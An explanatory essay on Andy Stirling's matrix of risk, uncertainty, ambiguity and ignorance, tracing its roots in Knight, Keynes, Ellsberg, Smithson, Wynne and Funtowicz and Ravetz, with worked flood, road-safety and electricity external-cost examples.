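# Stirling's matrix of risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

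## The four states of incomplete knowledge

The uncertainty matrix is a two-by-two table for sorting what people do not know about a technology or a hazard. Andy Stirling, a professor in the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, developed it in the late 1990s and has redrawn it several times since, taking most of his cases from energy, chemicals and genetically modified (GM) crops. An analyst places a problem in the table by judging how well people know the possible outcomes and how well they know the probability of each. The four resulting states are risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance, which Stirling collectively calls incertitude. He argues that probabilistic risk assessment suits only the state of risk. In this method, analysts list the possible outcomes, give each a size and a probability, and combine them into one figure or distribution.

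Stirling complains that experts also use risk assessment for uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. According to *Keep it complex*, his 2010 comment in *Nature*, policy-makers want a single definitive interpretation, partly because it justifies a decision and helps them manage the blame if things go wrong. Experts who admit that they do not know something tend to oblige by turning it into a measurable risk. In Stirling's experience of setting standards for toxic substances, committees can spend hours negotiating one reading of the evidence when it would often be more accurate to record why the members disagree.

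Nuclear accidents suggest how far wrong the resulting numbers can be. In his blog post *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling compared the models that regulators had used for years with the accident record. The models implied that a given reactor would suffer a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After the meltdowns at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, he put the actual rate at worse than once in 4,000 reactor-years, which is at least 250 times higher. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, that means a major release about every ten years. His estimate rests on few accidents, and a single tsunami accounts for three of the four reactors he names. Counting Fukushima as one accident would halve the rate, but it would still be more than 100 times what the models implied. The comparison does not prove that a sound probability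 was out of reach, since the modellers may just have calculated badly.

The damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer is a harder case for defenders of risk assessment, because there was no risk calculation to correct. CFCs seemed inert and harmless. At first nobody had formally listed ozone loss as a possible risk, and the warnings came from dissenters.

### Why the table has these two axes

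Stirling took the axes from risk assessment itself. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, identifies them as the two parameters of the conventional method: the magnitudes of the things that may happen, and the likelihood of each. In the simplest version the analyst multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the products:

R = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ

Here n is the number of outcomes on the list, p is the probability of an outcome and m is the size of the harm. A hypothetical riverside town has a 10% chance each year of a minor flood costing £1 million and a 1% chance of a major flood costing £20 million. Its expected loss is 0.10 × £1 million + 0.01 × £20 million, or £0.3 million a year.

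The analyst may have good or bad grounds for the probabilities, and good or bad grounds for the list of outcomes and their sizes, which makes four combinations. *Ciencia, precaución y evaluación de riesgos* (Stirling 2009), the authorised Spanish translation of a 2007 article in *EMBO Reports*, presents them as logical permutations that follow from the scientific definition of risk, so that anyone who accepts the definition will find them hard to reject. This seems right, because if risk requires two kinds of knowledge, either kind can be missing. But the argument doesn't show how often real problems fall outside the risk cell, so Stirling has to rely on cases for that.

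### The four states

| | Knowledge of outcomes unproblematic | Knowledge of outcomes problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of probabilities unproblematic | Risk: analysts can characterise both the outcomes and their probabilities with confidence. Example: routine floods. | Ambiguity: people disagree about how to define, select or value the outcomes. Example: what counts as harm from a GM crop. |
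| Knowledge of probabilities problematic | Uncertainty: analysts know the outcomes but have no firm basis for their probabilities. Example: floods under a changing climate. | Ignorance: nobody can fully characterise either the outcomes or their probabilities, so surprise is possible. Example: "mad cow disease" before anyone knew that people could catch it. |

The examples come from the grid in Stirling (2003), in *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, a paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization.

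Risk in this strict sense is narrower than the everyday word. It applies best to events that happen often, in familiar conditions, and leave good records. Examples include road and airline accidents, well-known diseases, and consumer products in normal use. If the riverside town has a century of flood records and the river has not changed, £0.3 million a year is a reasonable estimate to give the council. Stirling accepts probabilistic methods in such cases, though he adds that unforeseen possibilities and too much aggregation can undermine them even here.

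Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are still known, but their probabilities are not. His 2003 paper gives the example of a newly emerging pathogen. Everyone agrees to measure the outcome by the number of deaths, but neither data nor theory provides a basis for assigning probabilities to the possible death tolls. In the riverside town, suppose that the climate is changing and that equally credible models put the yearly chance of a major flood anywhere from 1% to 5%. The expected loss then ranges from £0.3 million to £1.1 million.

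Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, could reply that they can always produce one. They might weight the two ends of the range equally, take 3%, and report £0.7 million. Stirling accepts that people can form such judgements and build systematic analysis on them, but he objects that other judgements are equally plausible and give other answers, so reporting a single figure overstates what the evidence supports. The dispute is more about what the council loses by hearing "£0.7 million" instead of "£0.3 million to £1.1 million, depending on the model" than about whether a number can exist. The council loses nothing if it would build the same flood wall either way, but if its choice of wall depends on the model, the single figure leaves out the most useful information the analysts had.

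Ambiguity is the least intuitive of the four, because it can persist when nobody is in doubt about the facts. People can agree that an event is certain, or that it happened last year, and still disagree about which of its effects to count, how to group them and how much each matters. With GM crops, the harm in question might be ecological, agronomic or economic, or a matter of food safety, and regulators choose among these whether or not they notice. They also choose the question. "Is this safe?" and "is this the best option?" can lead to different verdicts on the same evidence. Back in the town, one party counts only damaged property. Another also counts a ruined wetland and the upheaval of families who have to move, and prices the major flood at £50 million. At the original 1% the expected loss is now £0.6 million, double the first answer, and no further measurement of the river will tell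 the council which figure to use. (Economists often use "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which Stirling calls uncertainty. Here the word always has Stirling's meaning.)

Ignorance means that the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. The 2007 article distinguishes it from uncertainty and ambiguity by the status of the problem's parameters, such as flood damage or the power of a substance to cause cancer. Under uncertainty people know and accept the parameters, under ambiguity they contest them, and under ignorance at least some of the parameters are unknown. Before scientists recognised that bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease", could pass to people, assessors did not have the human disease on their list, so they gave it no probability at all. Regulators likewise missed the harm from chemicals that disrupt hormones because they were looking for other mechanisms.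 For the town, the missing outcome might be contamination from an old landfill upstream that nobody remembers and that a major flood would wash into the water supply. Any such example is imperfect, because naming the landfill puts it on the list.

Surprises can also be pleasant. In *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, a working paper from about 1998, Stirling retells the story that Bell Labs was at first reluctant to patent the laser because it saw no use for it.

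### How the labels changed

That working paper contains an early form of the grid, with three columns and three rows, in which the top-right state is called "fuzziness". Over the next twelve years Stirling simplified the scales and renamed that state.

| Version | Knowledge of outcomes | Knowledge of probabilities | Top-right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1998 | continuum; set of discrete outcomes; poorly defined | firm basis; shaky basis; no basis | fuzziness |
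| 2001 | well-defined; poorly-defined | some basis; no basis | ambiguity |
| 2003 | not problematic; problematic | not problematic; problematic | ambiguity |
| 2007 | complete; problematic | complete; problematic | ambiguity |
| 2010 | unproblematic; problematic | unproblematic; problematic | ambiguity |

The most important change is the move from fuzziness to ambiguity. Fuzziness comes from fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics in which something can belong to a category by degrees. For example, a flood might be "severe" to degree 0.7. One analyst can assign such a number alone. Ambiguity requires at least two parties, or one who can see the matter in two ways, and a finer scale does not resolve it. By 2001 this kind of disagreement had its own cell in the matrix, but Stirling was already working on the problem before then. *Risk at a turning point* (Stirling, 1998) refers to the "intrinsic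 subjectivity" of the assumptions that frame a comparison of risks. *On science and precaution in the management of technological risk* (Stirling, 2001), first issued in May 1999, pairs ignorance with "incommensurability", the lack of a common measure for different kinds of harm, as the intractable problems in risk assessment.

The new column headings also suit ambiguity better. "Problematic" covers cases where two people define harm precisely but differently, whereas "poorly-defined" suggests vagueness that more careful drafting might fix.

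Removing the extra row also removed the distinction between firm and "shaky" probabilities. The early grid placed shaky, Bayesian probabilities in the risk quadrant, below the firm ones that analysts derive from observed frequencies. The accompanying text already expressed scepticism about the shaky ones, because slightly different and equally reasonable inputs can yield radically different results. With only two rows, an analyst has to classify a debatable probability as either risk or uncertainty. The 2001 test of "some basis" was much easier to pass than the 2007 test of "complete", so the same problem could count as risk under the 2001 wording and as uncertainty under the later one.

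Every version keeps the same two axes, with risk at the top left, uncertainty below it and ignorance at the bottom right. In each, Stirling denies that probabilistic methods can deal with ignorance. He also kept "incertitude" as the umbrella term. Specialists so often say "uncertainty" when they mean a calculated risk that, in his view, the word no longer reliably conveys doubt about the calculation. Stirling (2018), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Studies*, still recommended "incertitude" for this reason two decades after the early grid.

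### A heuristic and not a taxonomy

Stirling warns against sorting issues into the four states, such as placing aviation under risk and GM crops under ambiguity. In the 2016 paper he describes the states as "ideal-typical", a term from sociology for pure cases that a theorist simplifies on purpose, and says that in practice they typically occur together. The scheme is therefore a heuristic for noticing different aspects of a problem, "not a taxonomy" that assigns each problem to a single state. The 2007 article likewise describes the states as neither discrete nor mutually exclusive.

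Stirling's own examples show that one issue can fall under more than one state. Climate change appears in two cells of the 2003 grid, with floods under uncertainty and greenhouse scenarios under ambiguity. The working paper of about 1998 gave the health and environmental effects of GM crops as an example of ignorance, while the 2003 grid puts GM crops under ambiguity. Both placements are reasonable, because people disagreed about what would count as harm from the crops and also had reason to suspect effects that nobody had thought of.

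The definitions overlap as well. In 2003 Stirling described ignorance as ambiguity and uncertainty combined, compounded by the prospect that some important factors are unknown. That last condition does not follow from the two axes. People might have a complete list of outcomes but disagree about how to value them and lack probabilities for them. That problem belongs at the bottom right of the matrix, but it is not what Stirling means by ignorance. The mismatch arises because "problematic" on the horizontal axis covers both outcomes that people dispute and outcomes that nobody has imagined. This would be a serious fault in a taxonomy, but it matters less in a checklist, provided that the user asks about disputed outcomes and missing outcomes separately.

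The four states also describe what particular people know at a particular time. Once scientists understood what CFCs did in the stratosphere, ozone loss was no longer a matter of ignorance, although the chemistry had not changed. Stirling even treats the names of the states as secondary. He objects to regulatory practice that names only probabilistic risk, because officials then have no place to record other kinds of incomplete knowledge.

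Sorting the questions within a problem makes more sense than sorting the problem as a whole. A repository for radioactive waste, the subject of the 2003 paper, raises several kinds of question at once. Accident rates in excavation and transport may be a matter of risk. The movement of leaked material through groundwater over very long periods looks more like uncertainty. How to balance the exposure of workers against that of the public, or of people not yet born, is a matter of ambiguity. Stirling gives another example of ambiguity, a dispute about whether phasing out nuclear power should count as an option for managing its waste.

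## Earlier distinctions, from Knight and Keynes to Wynne and Ravetz

Most of the ideas in Stirling's matrix predate it. He traces uncertainty in the strict sense to two economists, Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. He borrows the phrase "contradictory certainties" for ambiguity from research on the Himalayas, and cites the sociologist Brian Wynne on ignorance. His own contribution was mainly to separate two questions that Knight and Keynes often treated as one, what could happen and how likely it is, and to include disagreement about values alongside them.

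### Knight's two kinds of uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why profit exists. In the pure theory of competition, rivals bid prices down to costs until no profit is left, yet real businesses make profits and losses. Knight attributed these to a kind of uncertainty that nobody can measure.

Knight used "risk" for chances that someone can measure and pool, and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can. Risk cannot explain profit, because a business can turn it into a cost. In Knight's example, some champagne bottles always burst, but in a fairly constant proportion. If a producer fills 100,000 bottles a year and each has an independent 2% chance of bursting, about 2,000 will burst, rarely over 100 more or fewer, and the producer adds the loss to the price. The owner of one warehouse cannot average out fires this way, but an insurer with thousands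 of customers can.

Knight distinguished them by how people arrive at a probability. Anyone can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. To find the probability of a fire, someone has to count past cases. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because the decision is too unusual to belong to any large group of similar ones, and so has to rely on what Knight called an estimate. Knight thought the differences were a matter of degree, since no two buildings are exactly alike and no decision is wholly without precedent.

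Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable chances gave Stirling the line between the top and bottom rows of his matrix. Stirling did not adopt Knight's qualification that someone facing a single, isolated decision will act the same way whether or not the chance is measurable, because they will form an estimate and act on it. This qualification bears directly on technology. A country may build only one repository for radioactive waste, for example, so on Knight's view the distinction might not matter there. That may be true for a lone decision-maker, but a public body has to defend its estimate to people who would have made a different one, and they will want to know whether it came from a thousand similar cases or from one engineer's judgement.

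Knight also mentioned, almost in passing, events so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgement. The idea is close to what Stirling calls ignorance, but Knight did not make it a category.

### What did Knight mean?

Textbooks usually define risk as known probabilities and uncertainty as unknown ones. Many economists drop the distinction on the Bayesian ground that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Milton Friedman did so in a passage that Mises Wire quotes.

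LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that Knight, like Friedman, accepted that people act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen through moral hazard, when insured people take less care, or through adverse selection, when the people most likely to claim are the keenest to buy insurance.

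Knight's text supports the first half of this reading well. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* the manufacturer estimates the outcome and also judges how likely the estimate is to be right. Knight rejected the idea of an objective probability that such a judgement is correct. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, an article that sides with Knight and Keynes, replies to LeRoy and Singell that both men did deny that people hold consistent subjective probabilities. The two positions are closer than they look, because Knight's examples are of rough guesses, and making a rough guess about one factory is much easier than holding a coherent set of probabilities about everything.

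The insurance half is weaker. Where Knight defines his terms, he says that uncertainty generally arises because a situation is so nearly unique that it cannot be grouped with others. He does not mention careless or secretive customers there.

Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, offer a third reading, in which the difficulty arises before anyone estimates probabilities. In fire insurance, everybody shares the categories "house burns down" and "house doesn't burn down". Even in a used-car market where sellers hide defects, buyers and sellers agree on what a bad car is. Knight's manufacturer has no such ready-made categories and has to work out what might happen before judging how likely it is. Townsend and colleagues (2024) also take Knight's true uncertainty to be about what is possible.

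If this is right, Stirling has put Knight's uncertainty in the wrong cell, or at least in one that is too narrow. Strict uncertainty assumes a known list of outcomes, and a manufacturer without such a list is closer to ignorance. But Langlois and Cosgel rely heavily on Knight's remark that there is no valid basis for "classifying instances", and in Knight's chapter an instance is usually a case, not an outcome. He considers counting how many factory extensions succeed and how many fail. The possible outcomes are clear in that example, but there is no set of extensions similar enough to count. So Knight's uncertainty seems to match Stirling's much of the time and to include some of what Stirling calls ignorance. The matrix works under either reading, since Stirling defines his own terms.

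Stirling's borrowing from the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti is harder to defend. Stirling quotes him to argue that probabilities "do not exist" outside the risk cell. But de Finetti meant that no probability exists outside people's beliefs, and he thought people could always state those beliefs as probabilities. His view supports Stirling's Bayesian critics more than it supports Stirling.

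### Keynes and Ellsberg on thin evidence

Keynes also published a book on the subject in 1921, *A Treatise on Probability*. Dow (2016) explains in *Uncertainty* that Keynes regarded a probability as a logical relation between a body of evidence and a conclusion. He noticed that a probability alone does not show how much evidence there is, and he called that amount the "weight" of the argument.

Keynes illustrated the idea with two urns, one containing black and white balls in equal numbers and the other containing them in unknown proportions. He put the probability of drawing a white ball at one half in both cases, but said that the first judgement had more weight. If someone then draws 100 balls from the second urn, putting each one back, and 50 are white, the probability is still one half, but it rests on much more evidence than before.

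Forty years later the American economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that this difference affects how people bet. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bettor wins a prize by drawing a ball of the colour they bet on. Many people prefer the first urn whether they have to bet on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices, because avoiding that urn when betting on red implies that the probability is below one half, while avoiding it when betting on black implies that it is above one half.

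Knight also used an urn as an example, and he thought that a bettor who knew only the two colours in it would have to act as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg's bettors don't act this way, and Ellsberg called what they were avoiding "ambiguity". Economists have used the word for unknown probabilities ever since. Dow cites a standard definition by Colin Camerer and Martin Weber, in which ambiguity comes from missing information that is relevant and that somebody could obtain. This is slightly narrower than Stirling's uncertainty, which also covers probabilities that no research could reveal.

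Weight comes in degrees, so it corresponds better to Stirling's first grid, with its middle row for "shaky" probabilities, than to the later ones.

By 1937 Keynes thought that the evidence on some matters was too thin to support any number. In an article answering critics of his *General Theory*, he wrote that "we simply do not know" about the price of copper twenty years ahead, the prospect of a European war or the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. He contrasted these matters with roulette.

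Stirling would put Keynes's examples in more than one cell. Everybody knew what form a copper price would take, and only its probability was missing, but nobody in 1937 could have listed all the forms society might take by 1970. Dow explains that Keynes treated the examples alike because he saw social systems as open, with new structures and ideas continually appearing. If nobody can list all the possible events, numerical probabilities will usually be missing too. In Stirling's terms, Keynes often attributes the lack of probabilities to ignorance. Stirling's matrix also allows for probabilities to be missing when the list of outcomes is complete, as with the copper price.

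### Ignorance as a subject of its own

Knight and Keynes paid little attention to the possibility that the list of outcomes is incomplete. Brian Loasby, a British economist, gave it more prominence in *Choice, Complexity and Ignorance* (1976). He observed that people who say they are uncertain usually lack more than the odds. They may not know what the possible outcomes are, or even how the problem is structured. He also argued that real choice depends on this lack of knowledge. If a manager knew every option and every consequence, and the logic of choice were complete, a calculation would determine the answer and leave the manager nothing to choose.

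In *Ignorance and Uncertainty* (1989), the social scientist Michael Smithson classified kinds of ignorance, with "ignorance" as the broadest term, and divided them into error and irrelevance. Error includes distorted and incomplete knowledge. Uncertainty is one kind of incompleteness, and he divided it into probability, ambiguity and vagueness, with fuzziness as a kind of vagueness. Irrelevance covers what people decline to look into, for instance because the topic is taboo.

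Stirling names both books among the sources of the grid, and his early label "fuzziness" matches a term in Smithson's scheme. But Smithson treats uncertainty as a branch of ignorance, whereas Stirling places the two side by side under incertitude. Stirling also has no separate category for irrelevance. This is an unfortunate omission, because outcomes often end up in his ignorance cell after being judged irrelevant. Regulators may leave an outcome off their list because science has not discovered it, or because somebody decided early on that it was outside their remit. In the second case, a literature search and a few awkward questions can help.

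### People who are sure of different things

In the mid-1980s Michael Thompson and Michael Warburton described a dispute in which the experts, unlike people facing unknown odds or unknown outcomes, had very little doubt but still could not agree. The two were studying deforestation in the Himalayas, which was commonly blamed on villagers cutting fuelwood faster than the forests could grow. Expert estimates of fuelwood use per person differed by a factor of 67. The highest estimates implied that the mountains would soon be bare, and the lowest that the forest was expanding. Each estimate had confident supporters, often in institutions whose programmes it suited. Thompson and Warburton called this a situation of contradictory certainties.

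Stirling uses their phrase to describe ambiguity, and it conveys well that the parties may not feel uncertain at all. The Himalayan case is not a pure example, though. How much wood a household burns is a factual question, and better surveys would narrow a 67-fold range. Stirling's ambiguity also covers disputes that would survive perfect surveys, such as whether the problem is too many villagers, bad forestry policy or poverty. Later writers have drawn the line more neatly. In Boschetti, in *A graphical representation of uncertainty in complex decision making*, there is a useful pair of terms from Marcela Brugnach and colleagues, who separate knowing "too little" from knowing "too differently". (Stirling's other support for ambiguity is Kenneth Arrow's work on combining preferences.)

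The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz also considered disputed values alongside missing knowledge, but they added urgency, which Stirling's grid lacks. In 1986, in a passage that *Science and Uncertainty* quotes, Ravetz wrote that when policymakers ask scientists what will happen, and when, the scientists must usually answer "We don't know". He and Funtowicz then asked how science should advise on decisions that cannot wait for a better answer.

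Their diagram has two axes. The horizontal axis is system uncertainty, which rises from technical problems such as imprecise measurement, through doubts about method, to doubts about whether anyone understands the system at all. The vertical axis is decision stakes, meaning the costs, benefits and commitments involved in the choice. When both are low, applied science is enough. When either is moderate, the decision also needs professional judgement, such as a surgeon's or a consulting engineer's. When either is high, the problem calls for what they named post-normal science. The name refers to Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within a framework they all accept. *What is Uncertainty and Why Does it Matter?* (Scoones, 2019) summarises post-normal science as involving an "extended peer community" in scientific disputes and policy-making. This community might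 include residents, patients or fishermen as well as specialists.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's second axis measures how much people stand to gain or lose, not how much anyone knows. For example, if doctors have measured a vaccine's rare but severe side effect across millions of doses, its probability is well established. If everyone also agrees on what counts as harm, the matter belongs in Stirling's risk cell. Funtowicz and Ravetz could still call it post-normal, because parents and health officials have so much at stake. Conversely, a gardener who crosses two unfamiliar plants may be in near-total ignorance, but no public authority needs to care. The matrix therefore helps an analyst choose a method, but the analyst has to assess the stakes separately to decide how much time and money the problem deserves.

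Stirling cites Funtowicz and Ravetz's 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, when he argues that appraisals should draw on more kinds of knowledge than regulators normally consult, but he does not adopt their diagram.

### Wynne and the category without a cell

The closest forerunner of the matrix is Wynne's *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992), which distinguished risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. Wynne defined the first three much as Stirling later would, and added that ignorance becomes more dangerous as society builds more on the knowledge it has.

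Officials can find ignorance hard to discuss. *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019), a set of lecture slides, reproduces an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of one British advisory body asked the chair of another, which assessed releases of GM organisms, whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which ones. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, the chair said it was impossible to respond and declined to add a warning to the committee's advice to ministers.

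Wynne's fourth term, indeterminacy, covers two things, the first of which is open-ended social behaviour. Around 1980 British government advisers judged the weedkiller 2,4,5-T safe if people used it as directed. Farm workers replied that on real farms the instructions went missing, protective clothing was unavailable and work did not stop when the wind changed. The size of the hazard depended on what employers, suppliers and sprayers would do, which no study of the chemical could determine. Their behaviour also had no fixed value to measure, because it could change with wages, inspections or the safety advice itself.

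The other is conditional knowledge. Scientific results hold under the conditions in which researchers obtained them, and people forget those conditions. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the British government restricted sheep sales in parts of Cumbria and expected to lift the ban in about three weeks. Its scientists based this estimate on the behaviour of radioactive caesium in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, plants kept taking up the caesium and sheep kept eating them. The last restrictions did not end until 2012. In a similar example, Wynne says NASA's satellite data contained evidence of the ozone hole, but the agency had programmed its system to treat changes that large as false readings.

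Indeterminacy has no cell in Stirling's grid because it falls outside the grid's two questions. It concerns whether what people know about will stay the same, and whether their knowledge applies where they want to use it. It can therefore affect any cell, even the one that looks safest. The riverside town had a century of flood records, so its expected loss fell under risk. If the council builds a wall and developers respond by putting up 500 houses behind it, the next major flood to overtop the wall may do far more than £20 million of damage. The records and the arithmetic were correct, but both depended on where people lived.

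Someone who uses only Stirling's matrix may conclude that more research can fill every gap, when part of the answer depends on decisions that people have yet to make. An easy remedy is for the analyst to write down, for every entry, including those under risk, whose behaviour and what physical conditions they have taken for granted.

Wynne says that he first published these distinctions and that Stirling elaborated and improved them. Both were editors of the 2001 study of environmental hazards that contains the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*. The first lesson is to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk, with no mention of ambiguity. Wynne also chaired the European Commission expert group that produced *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (Felt, Wynne and colleagues, 2007), and Stirling was a member.

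### Translating between vocabularies

"Ambiguity" is the term most likely to cause confusion. If an adviser tells the riverside town's council that its main problem is ambiguity, meaning the dispute over the wetland, an economist on the council will naturally ask for better estimates of how often the river floods.

| Term | Who uses it | Nearest state in the matrix | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
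| Ambiguity | Economists since Ellsberg | Uncertainty | Economists often assume that someone could obtain the missing information |
| Measurable uncertainty | Knight | Risk | Knight's test is whether people can group similar cases |
| Unmeasurable uncertainty | Knight | Uncertainty | On Langlois and Cosgel's reading it includes ignorance |
| Low weight of evidence | Keynes in 1921 | Uncertainty | Weight comes in degrees |
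| Fundamental uncertainty | Dow, following Keynes | Uncertainty and ignorance together | The list of outcomes is often open |
| Uncertainty, in the broad sense | Scoones | Uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance together | Scoones also uses "incertitude" for this |
| Ignorance, in the broad sense | Smithson | Incertitude | It includes error and topics that people avoid |
| Unknown unknowns | Engineers, soldiers and Donald Rumsfeld | Ignorance | Stirling's ignorance includes gaps that people suspect but cannot specify |
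| Contradictory certainties; knowing "too differently" | Thompson and Warburton; Brugnach and colleagues | Ambiguity | Some of the disputes are factual |
| System uncertainty | Funtowicz and Ravetz | Runs from risk to ignorance | Their other axis, decision stakes, has no counterpart |
| Indeterminacy | Wynne | None | It can affect every state |

Engineers and statisticians often use another pair of terms, which do not match the cells of Stirling's matrix one to one. They call uncertainty "aleatory" (Boschetti's term is "ontological") when it comes from chance in the process itself, and "epistemic" when more knowledge could reduce it. The next throw of a fair die is aleatory and falls under risk. An epistemic gap may concern a probability, which puts it under uncertainty, or an outcome nobody has thought of, which puts it under ignorance, so an analyst still has to find out what is missing.

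## What probabilistic risk assessment needs in order to work

Probabilistic risk assessment suits familiar, well-recorded hazards such as road accidents. Suppose a county wants to know how much harm crashes on its roads do each year. Its analysts first list the outcomes: deaths, serious injuries, and crashes that only damage vehicles.

Next the analysts give each outcome a size in dollars: $2.6 million for a death, $200,000 for a serious injury and $5,000 for a crash without serious injury. *Valuing the Environmental Impacts of Electricity Generation* (Sundqvist and Soderholm 2002) reports that ExternE, a European Commission project on the unpriced costs of energy, used the $2.6 million figure in 1995 for a "statistical life". The term refers to small risks across many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $26 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $2.6 million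 to prevent one death on average.

They take the probabilities from the county's records, which show 200 deaths, 3,000 serious injuries and 40,000 lesser crashes over the past ten years. Since each outcome occurs many times a year, the average yearly number replaces the probability in the formula for expected loss:

R = (20 × $2.6 million) + (300 × $200,000) + (4,000 × $5,000) = $132 million a year

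The county can use the same figures to choose between safety measures. Crash barriers that prevent five deaths a year would save $13 million, and redesigned junctions that prevent 80 serious injuries would save $16 million. If the two cost the same, the junctions are better value. A year later, the analysts can compare the new crash figures with their forecast and correct it.

### Three requirements

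The calculation needs a complete list of outcomes, because the sum leaves out any outcome that nobody listed. If the county's new road surface sheds a dust that damages people's lungs, $132 million may still be right for crashes, but it understates the total harm from the roads. An incomplete list can also distort the probabilities of the items on it. If investigators assign every dam failure to one of three known causes when a fourth cause produced some of them, they will overestimate the probability of at least one of the three.

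Probabilistic risk assessment also needs a common scale of harm, so that deaths and damaged cars can be added together. The people who use the result have to accept how that scale weighs one against the other. Sundqvist and Soderholm mention a South African study that valued a statistical life at up to $5.6 million. At that figure the county's barriers save $28 million a year and the junctions still save $16 million, so the ranking reverses even though the crash statistics are the same. The ranking switches at $3.2 million per death, so the county's councillors only have to agree on whether the value is above or below that figure.

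The last requirement is a basis for the probabilities, which Stirling says can be either relevant past experience or a reliable scientific model. With 200 deaths on record, chance variation leaves the county's yearly death rate uncertain by about 14% either way, at 95% confidence. For a single junction with two deaths in ten years, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 a year. Even a long record helps only if traffic, vehicles and drivers stay much the same.

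Historical records are too short to establish the probability of very rare events. If a plant has a probability p of a serious accident each year, the chance of n plant-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when p × n is about 3, so n accident-free plant-years can rule out only rates above roughly 3/n. To show from experience alone that a reactor has a large release less than once in a million years, the industry would need about 3 million reactor-years without one. The world's 400 or so reactors would take about 7,500 years to accumulate that many. A probability that small has to come from a model, which typically combines the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Engineers can test each rate, but it is much harder to test whether the model includes every way the parts can fail together.

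A new technology may have no useful record. In *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) discuss gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. They point out that a probabilistic assessment of such a product has to start from experts' opinions, because its operating history is too short or the harmful outcomes are too rare. Bayesians would accept those opinions as probabilities, but the opinions still need testing, and the paper's idealised procedure ends by comparing the predictions with what happens.

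Each of Stirling's other three states breaks at least one of the requirements:

| State | Complete list of outcomes | Agreed scale of harm | Basis for the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about what belongs on it | No | Possibly |
| Ignorance | No | At most for the known outcomes | No |

Under uncertainty, an analyst can at least replace each missing probability with a range. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that drew on about 370 publications, Kutej and Rass (2026) treat ignorance as a separate category because even a plausible range has no meaning there. They also found that probabilistic methods still predominate.

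Stirling argued in 2003 that under uncertainty the options "cannot be ranked even in relative terms". This goes too far, because some comparisons are still possible when an unmet requirement invalidates the risk calculation. If the barriers cost less than the junctions and prevented more harm in every possible outcome, they would be the better choice whatever the probabilities were.

### Caution with familiar risks

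Stirling's warnings about unforeseen possibilities and too much aggregation apply even to the county's roads. The county's records would be a poor guide if electric scooters suddenly became popular. For consumer products, "normal use" is also a large assumption, because accident records for ladders cover only the ways people have used them so far.

Aggregation hides who suffers the harm and how. The county's $132 million would be the same whether most of the dead were drivers or children walking to school. Stirling lists other things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as whether people chose the exposure or could control it, and whether the deaths come singly or in a few large disasters. An airline with a 1% yearly chance of a crash that kills 200 people has the same expected toll as a road on which two people die every year, but a regulator could reasonably worry more about the airline.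 These omissions don't justify abandoning the calculation for familiar risks. The county can publish the $132 million with a breakdown by victim and type of crash.

### The energy studies

Stirling's main evidence against wider use of the method comes from studies of the "external costs" of electricity. These are harms that a power producer imposes on other people without paying for them, such as illness from smoke. Analysts estimate the harms, convert them to money and divide by the electricity produced to get a cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Stirling regards this field as one of the most mature uses of quantitative risk comparison, which makes it a demanding test of his argument.

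Stirling published his first comparison in 1997, in *Limits to the value of external costs*. The paper charted 32 studies of modern coal power, dating from 1979 to 1995, whose results varied enormously. He also found that the published values supported several different rankings of the generating technologies.

The larger comparison covers 63 studies and eight technologies. Stirling has used it repeatedly since 2003, but the survey is by Sundqvist and Soderholm, who converted the results to US cents at 1998 prices:

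| Technology | Estimates | Lowest (cents/kWh) | Median (cents/kWh) | Highest (cents/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36 | 0.004 | 6.38 | 67.72 |
| Oil | 20 | 0.03 | 9.11 | 39.93 |
| Gas | 31 | 0.003 | 2.62 | 13.22 |
| Nuclear | 21 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 64.45 |
| Hydro | 16 | 0 | 0.32 | 26.26 |
| Wind | 18 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Solar | 11 | 0 | 0.76 | 2.20 |
| Biomass | 22 | 0 | 2.68 | 22.09 |

The highest estimate of the harm from coal power is about 17,000 times the lowest, and for nuclear power the ratio is over 200,000. At the time, the cheapest new power plants produced electricity for 2.5 to 7 cents per kWh. On these estimates, the harm from coal could be trivial compared with that cost or roughly ten times as large.

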